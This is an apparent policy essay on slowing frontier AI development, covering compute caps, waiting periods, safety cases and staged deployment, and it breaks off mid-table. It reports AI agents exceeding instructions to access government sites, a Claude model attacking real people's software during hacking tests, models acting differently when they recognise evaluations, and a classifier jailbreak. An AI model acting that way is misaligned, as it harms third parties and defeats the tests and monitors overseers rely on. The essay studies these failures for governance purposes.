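A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. If so, compute caps could be less effective at slowing capability gains. But loss falls both when a company uses more compute and when it uses compute better, so the loss curve alone can't show how much each contributed.

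In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model, nicknamed Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then quickly train larger models on the chips it had accumulated. If gw is right, the sudden drop in loss is a one-off and doesn't show that progress has permanently sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

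Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year. At these rates, a training run two years from now would match one that uses 3.5 to 12 times as much computing power today.

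A cap on single runs might also hold back some of these gains, because certain algorithms bring large benefits only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson guesses that such algorithms would do little to hold back an intelligence explosion.

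Pachocki would limit the loss itself. Companies would agree on a series of loss levels and promise not to pass each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. The limit would apply however a company reached that loss, so it couldn't get around the limit with better pretraining algorithms.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By Mowshowitz's reading, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same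 basic point about reinforcement learning in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. A cap on all research compute would cover both stages.

### What happens when a cap ends

A limit can also store up progress for later. Suppose a company's largest training run triples in size every year, and better software triples what each calculation achieves. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. Suppose a law then caps training runs at their present size for two years but doesn't restrict research.

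| Time | Effective compute without the cap | Effective compute with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 9 | 3 |
| After two years, as the cap ends | 81 | 9 |
| Four months later, if the company catches up fully | 168 | 168 |
| Four months later, if it only resumes its old rate | 168 | 19 |

If the company catches up after two slower years, it goes through 16 months of normal growth in four months, and this may happen just when AI is most dangerous.

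AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the outcome somewhere between the last two rows. Companies learn from each large run how to do the next, so they can't simply skip to a run nine times as big. Better models also bring in revenue, investors and staff, and a company under a cap has had less of all three. The effect also depends heavily on how the limit ends. A court ruling or a scare about a rival country could remove it overnight, while a ceiling that rises gradually leaves a smaller backlog of unused compute. If the ceiling in the example had risen 1.7-fold a year, the backlog would have been threefold instead of ninefold.

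Slowing research also helps. If the law had also held software progress to 1.7-fold a year, the company could still have made a training run nine times as large when the cap ended, but its effective compute would have reached only 27 instead of 81. About six months of the delay would have remained even if the company had fully caught up in compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes this argument against limits that only postpone training runs. Unused software also tends to spread, so Chinese companies might steal it before American companies were allowed to use it.

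The danger is greatest when a limit stops software progress but lets chips accumulate. Plan A would do this under a deal between America and China from about 2030. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed. Compute would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without that growth would therefore take two weeks in 2033, and less than a day by 2040.

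Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least initially, of stopping chip production while letting software advance slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy chips they already had. But software leaks to secret projects much more easily than hardware does. Extra compute is probably also a safer route to capability, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.

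The 15% cap has a milder version of this problem, because moving chips to customers doesn't get rid of them. If the cap ended and the company in Larsen and Dean's example went back to 64%, its research compute would jump more than fourfold in a day. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, progress would be nearly three times as fast.

A long cap might reduce the overhang it creates. If AI improves more slowly for five years, customers may want fewer chips, which would leave chipmakers with less money and less practice for improving them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* raises this possibility but treats it as uncertain, because it depends on hard questions about the economics of the AI industry. The essay adds that a chip shortage would also make the overhang smaller.

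### Hiding and mislabelling compute

A company can cheat on a limit by mislabelling jobs that auditors see or by running jobs on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland argues that almost every pacing proposal therefore needs an audit of all of a company's compute, even if the proposal has no rules about compute. For example, a company required to delay using its new models internally could otherwise use them early on unmonitored chips.

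Tight limits are more sensitive to cheating than loose ones. A company that hides 10% of its compute from auditors raises its research compute by two-thirds if the cap is 15%, but by less than a sixth if the cap is 64%. A strict cap therefore needs much better auditing than a loose one to achieve its expected delay.

Honest companies would also find some jobs hard to label. Serving customers, for example, produces conversations that can become training data. A friendly outside company could buy access to a model, use it to generate data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would stop companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a broader rule that counts compute as research if the company controls it and the results help its research in any way. Regulators would also have to add up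 the compute of related companies, or a developer could split itself in two and get two allowances.

Auditors can subtract the compute that serves customers from the company's total and compare the remainder with the research it reports. They can also look for large training runs, which are much harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments. The essay lists this as one benefit of keeping a cap on single runs as a backstop.

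Even if a company doesn't cheat, its safety research will produce some capability gains. When the AI Futures Project simulated its own proposal, it assumed that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% used for them directly. The company would then effectively have 10% of its compute for capabilities, twice the official limit of 5%.

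## Staged training and waiting periods

To enforce a compute cap, auditors have to monitor a company's chip use daily. Regulators could instead control when the company takes its next step. In a conditional stage, training or internal use continues only after the model passes a test or a reviewer accepts a safety case. During a waiting period of fixed length, the company may not use a new model to help build stronger ones.

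OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, so there is now a short record of what companies do with extra time. This record mainly helps to test the second step in the case for a speed limit, that people will use the extra time to reflect.

### One model under each design

Suppose a company already uses model A and is building model B. It will pretrain B, improve it with reinforcement learning, give it to staff and finally sell it.

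With conditional stages, the company has to pass a check before each of these steps. Before pretraining, it might have to show that thieves couldn't copy B's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before reinforcement learning, it might have to show that B can't reach the internet from its training environment. Before staff use B to write code, it might have to test whether B takes actions nobody authorised. If a check fails, B goes no further until somebody fixes the problem, which could take a day or a year.

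A check can also be quick. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour window for alignment tests before staff could use the model in tools that act on their own.

Suppose the company faces a waiting period instead, and B finishes training on March 1. B can start helping to build model C on March 15 if the wait is 14 days, or between April 30 and May 30 if it is 60 to 90 days. Until then, the company's researchers must use A for that work, though they may use B for other work, such as serving customers. Nobody has to prove anything about B, and the wait ends on the same day whether or not the staff have tested B.

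If a new model arrives every three months, a 90-day wait keeps capability research about one generation behind the company's best model. With a 14-day wait, researchers can use the newest model for 11 weeks out of every 13.

### When to test again

A company that tests only finished models may discover a dangerous ability long after it appears. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short.

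An early draft of OpenAI's safety framework required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. A sixteenfold increase would therefore include four rounds of tests. Testing at every fourfold increase would give only two rounds, leaving more room for a dangerous ability to appear between tests.

Better algorithms make compute a poor guide here too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks dangerous capabilities in particular areas, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, does use legal compute thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

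Anthropic's rules also depend on its rivals. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic, if it has a lead, to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends if it loses the lead. Amodei says the gap between American frontier companies is rarely more than a few months, so the rule might never require a longer delay than that.

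Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would pause related work. They would resume only after studying the capability, adding precautions and meeting set safety thresholds. The first of its four versions was voluntary and relied on public pressure. The companies that paused in 2026 followed parts of this plan, but their pauses didn't oblige anyone else to stop.

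### OpenAI's pauses

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small pause in July that may be OpenAI's most instructive. Staff had limited access to a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new tests and improve alignment.

Here people clearly used the time to learn something, but they learned it by using the model. If OpenAI had waited without letting anybody use it, the old tests might have kept missing the same failures.

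The August pause was larger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, when OpenAI published its account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

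Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure environment first. It used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet, attack its own defences and monitor more of its work. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model's own work, which makes later research more expensive.

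In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but didn't meet OpenAI's safety standard.

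A second pause so soon could mean that the August work fixed too little, or that better monitoring was catching more unauthorised actions. To tell which, outsiders would need the rate of these actions before and after August, counted the same way.

A company's confidence is also a vague condition for ending a pause. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, set clearer conditions after agents in its tests acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute had promised to make before resuming its riskiest hacking tests: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It resumed most testing once it had made them. An auditor could check whether the institute made these changes, though they don't prove that the agents will stay within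 bounds.

By November, OpenAI had turned its new practices into review stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and a model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment. During internal use, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for release it adds protection against misuse. In the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs offline. Jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

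These concrete changes support the second link better than a promise to be careful would. But the 35 seconds run only from the order to the halt, and somebody has to notice the problem first.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and wider pacing of frontier AI development. He also announced steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

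Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January but continued other research. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the next model's alignment. He says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay.

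*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

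So Anthropic did use at least some of the delay as it said it would. The number of fixes is much weaker evidence for the third link, because one serious remaining fault may matter more than 18,000 trivial ones that were fixed. It would be more useful to know whether a skilled outside team finds it harder to steal the weights in January than it would have in November. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable measure of improved alignment either, though the delay isn't over yet.

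As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for other things during that time. The purpose is to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The announcement came on November 30, so there are no results yet.

Amodei hopes that voluntary steps like these will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others hurry. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

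Besides relying on imitation, he proposes a law that would let a government agency block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. States could add stricter rules in most cases, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

### How much time the delays gain

AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, so a ban on all AI help would stop a lot of harmless work. Under Amodei's waiting period, nobody has to separate harmless work from dangerous work, because researchers can use any model for either once it is old enough. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

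Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the company kept up a 14-day wait throughout takeoff, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

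The pretraining delay does so little because it happens only once, and researchers can spend the six weeks improving existing models and the methods that the postponed run could use. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company with rivals only a few months behind. Both can be true, because the delay may erase a large part of Anthropic's commercial lead and still barely change when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities.

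A waiting period applies to every new model and slows the process by which better AI speeds up AI research. It costs little while models improve slowly, because last month's assistant is nearly as good as this month's. It costs far more once each model greatly speeds up work on the next. If AI's contribution makes research twice as fast every D days, working with assistance that is L days old reduces the speed of research at that moment by a fraction

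1 − 2^(−L/D).

This leaves out other limits on research, but shows why the same wait can have very different effects:

| Time for research speed to double | Speed lost with a 14-day wait | Speed lost with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3% | 13% |
| Two months | 15% | 57% |

The delays also carry over. If C is late, it starts helping with the next model late, and that model has its own wait. This fits Lifland's results, in which a 14-day wait delays the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

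Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant a 10% gain on some index, a company could make twelve upgrades of 9% each without waiting and end up with a score 2.8 times as high. A law could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model to complete its wait.

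Lifland would prefer a longer wait, but he sees value in Anthropic practising with a short one. A company that has never kept its best model from its researchers may find it hard to start doing so in an emergency.

### Whether safety cases can set the pace

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to use the time, whereas a safety case at least requires someone to think about the model and write down their reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that this reasoning has to be structured, hold up to challenge and cover a particular use of the system. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

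A case for letting staff use a new model might rest on three arguments: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, it isn't inclined to, and monitors would stop it if it tried. If each argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, there would be a one in a thousand chance that all three were wrong.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that this kind of check would come too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. In his view, even a perfect test of whether deploying a model would cause harm wouldn't be enough, because thieves could steal a company's algorithms and build something dangerous with them. He also argues that promising to stop in future does less to persuade China than stopping now.

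The faster capability grows, the lower a safe threshold for starting a review has to be. If capability doubles every four months and training continues during a two-month review, capability rises by 41% before the company reaches a decision. If capability doubles every two months, the rise over the same review is 100%.

Checking before training would answer part of this objection. OpenAI's September guidelines would require safety documents before a reinforcement learning run continues, and Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect its weights. A safety case that covered theft could also block a model even if it behaved perfectly. But checks on individual models wouldn't stop researchers from discovering algorithms that others could steal and use.

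Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval. They might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and a dangerous model could go ahead with official approval. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

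Westover would rather start with cruder limits. These include a six-month wait before new models can help with AI research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that work, and a cap on research compute spending, set either at 10% of its level at the end of 2026 or at zero. Auditors could apply these without deciding whether a particular model is safe.

The best argument for safety cases is that a fixed wait can end before anyone has solved the problem, or continue long after. Westover agrees that risk assessment should help set the pace, but warns that safety cases could cause too long a pause. A law could combine the two methods by making companies wait at least 60 days and letting an agency extend the wait if the safety case was weak.

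Lifland doubts that governments can avoid contested judgements about which models to block. He still wants them to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### Models that recognise tests

Most safety cases would rely heavily on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that during pre-release testing, one model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

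A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity to find cases where this recognition does change their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

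In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to cheat on a task. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when peralice told it in one line of the prompt that the task measured agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If a company required a cheating rate below 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass with that line and fail without it. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

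OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

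The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed the purpose of the test, so the two findings may be compatible. Together they suggest that a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A company can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

The problem also weakens the three-argument safety case. A model that recognised tests could hide its abilities, behave well and avoid alarming the monitors. If there were a 5% chance of this, all three arguments would fail together at least 5% of the time, fifty times the rate if their errors were independent.

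Failing a test is informative even when most unsafe models can pass it. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and 80% of them pass, that chance rises to 17%, close to the 20% before testing. A model that fails in that case still has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

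An incident at UK AISI shows why evaluators shouldn't excuse a failure because the model believed it was in a simulation. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic assessed its overall alignment risk as low. In July the model tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's hacking tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replays of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

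The incident shows that a model can pass a company's checks and then do something its developer would never have approved, though one incident doesn't prove that Anthropic's overall rating was wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the main means of control. It favours gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, so that a company must renew its permission as people learn how the model behaves in real use.

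## Staged deployment and its record

The Institute for Security and Technology favours gradual release, usually called staged deployment. A developer limits a finished model to a few users or uses at first, then widens access later. AI companies have done this since 2019, so it has a longer record than training pauses or compute caps. It slows outsiders' access to a capability more than it slows the growth of the capability itself, which means outsiders also have to use the extra time well.

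### From staff to open weights

The developer's own staff use the model first. In real work they find failures that tests miss, as OpenAI's staff did in July with the model trained for long tasks. The company can end this stage at any time and lose only some work.

Selected partners usually get access next. They learn whether high test scores predict performance in practice, and how long people take to check the model's output. The company can revoke their access too, but they keep whatever the model has already made for them, which might include a working method of attack.

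Then the developer opens the model to everyone, with filters. Many of these are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and block them. This stage can reveal rare failures because so many people use the model. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of a million. Fifty partners who each run 1,000 sessions would together have about a 5% chance of seeing it even once, whereas a hundred million public sessions would produce about a hundred cases. Public users also try harder than partners to trick the filters.

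Finally, some developers publish the weights. Anybody with enough chips can then run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. Outsiders can study it in much more detail, but the developer can only apply their findings to its next model. Nobody can undo the release, since copies are small and easy to hide.

### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English, in four sizes over nine months. It feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

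OpenAI and its partners studied the models between releases. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also looked for misuse of the smaller versions and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of it.

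The staged release of GPT-2 doesn't show that waiting prevented harm. No disaster followed the partial releases or the full one, but that could be because the delay gave people time to prepare or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Two outside researchers had already published their own copy of the largest model in August, so the last three months of waiting withheld very little.

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic held back a model. InfoQ (2026) described Reddit commenters who brought up GPT-2 while debating whether the new model's danger was hype.

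### How big a jump Mythos was

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model was too good at hacking for a public release. The company instead gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls this a "head start" for the people who defend important software.

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers these two skills separately. It combines about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference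 between the two models, partly because they were looking at scores from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up, most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages.

The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so much of the increase may have come from people searching harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

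If Schneier is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with models anyone could use, so Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to turn flaws into attacks. Epoch AI's evidence of a jump in that ability is strong.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The partners used their head start to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software by May 22, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed in total.

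Work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic had been scanning it since February with an early version of the model. By May 22 it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. For each flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a fix. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

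The May totals for flaws of every severity come from Coopersmith (2026), who quoted them on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November totals come from that month's version of Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
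| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix. Still, the backlog grew threefold in the five months that were meant to let maintainers catch up.

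In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) found problems with Anthropic's numbers. Nearly five months into the project, Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the mismatches are in Anthropic's published data, and they are a good reason to treat the exact counts with caution.

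### Opening the model and closing it again

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and said that Anthropic had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards improved that much in a week or Anthropic lowered its standard.

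Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers for a wide range of requests. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

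Anthropic timed the release of Fable 5 according to how ready its filters were, rather than how much of the world's software had been fixed. It came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when most of the reported flaws in open-source software were still unfixed.

Three days later, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique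 more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding work more often. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic had worked with officials for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported, and public access resumed on July 1.

This shows that a company can withdraw a model it hosts from hundreds of millions of people at very short notice, but can't recall anything they have already made with the model. The order was meant to counter hacking, but it also left the defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

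### The same months without a head start

We can't know what would have happened with a public release in April 2026, but we can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly what the head start could have achieved.

A typical serious flaw takes two weeks to fix, and the people who found it customarily wait about 45 more days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the fix. The whole process takes about 59 days, so only flaws that reached maintainers in the first four days after April 7 would have completed it before Fable 5 came out. Some open-source projects had longer because scanning had been under way since February.

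If Fable 5's filters work, though, the head start didn't end in June, because partners could still use the model's full hacking ability and attackers couldn't. It would end when somebody released an equally capable model without good filters. Anthropic expected many companies to have models that capable within six to 12 months, and OpenAI had one in less than three. On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark while producing only a third as much output. OpenAI filtered its model too. If it hadn't, much of the advantage Anthropic was protecting would have disappeared.

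An unfiltered release in April would have given attackers several months of progress in exploit writing at once. But it would also have helped every defender instead of 50 organisations, and Anthropic could still have given away $100 million of use. The restriction itself is valuable only if defenders need more time than attackers. The patching figures suggest they do, since an attacker needs one working exploit, while defenders need somebody to write each fix and millions of people to install it.

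Data on real attacks are still inconclusive. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 published flaws found with help from AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Of the 126 published flaws credited to Anthropic's project, they had used one. Attackers used about 200 flaws of all kinds within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier years, but the median time from publication to a known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

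VulnCheck concludes that people have overhyped the danger, but the figures would be the same if the danger was real and the head start worked, an ambiguity that also arose with GPT-2. The public also had Fable 5 for only three days of that half-year, so the figures are almost no evidence about a general release of a Mythos-class model.

The head start probably helped the partners a good deal, because they could fix their own code quickly, and helped users of volunteer-run software much less. A longer head start would have helped those users more only if maintainers had also had more people to write the fixes.

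### Several versions of one model

OpenAI took GPT-5.6 through the same stages much faster. The US government asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI shared with officials. OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the default, partly because it keeps the best tools from defenders. During the preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its filters stopped misuse without keeping legitimate users from their normal work. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gave July 9 as the date for wider release, 13 days after the preview began, and Notebookcheck confirmed that the model was generally available.

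A developer can keep offering a limited-access version after the public release. OpenAI had already offered a special version of GPT-5.5 to people who protect critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two access tiers that followed for GPT-5.6 in August. Vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier get GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking filters. Those in Daybreak Red get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can check whether an exploit works and do more advanced research on flaws.

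| Version | Share of advanced hacking requests answered in OpenAI's tests |
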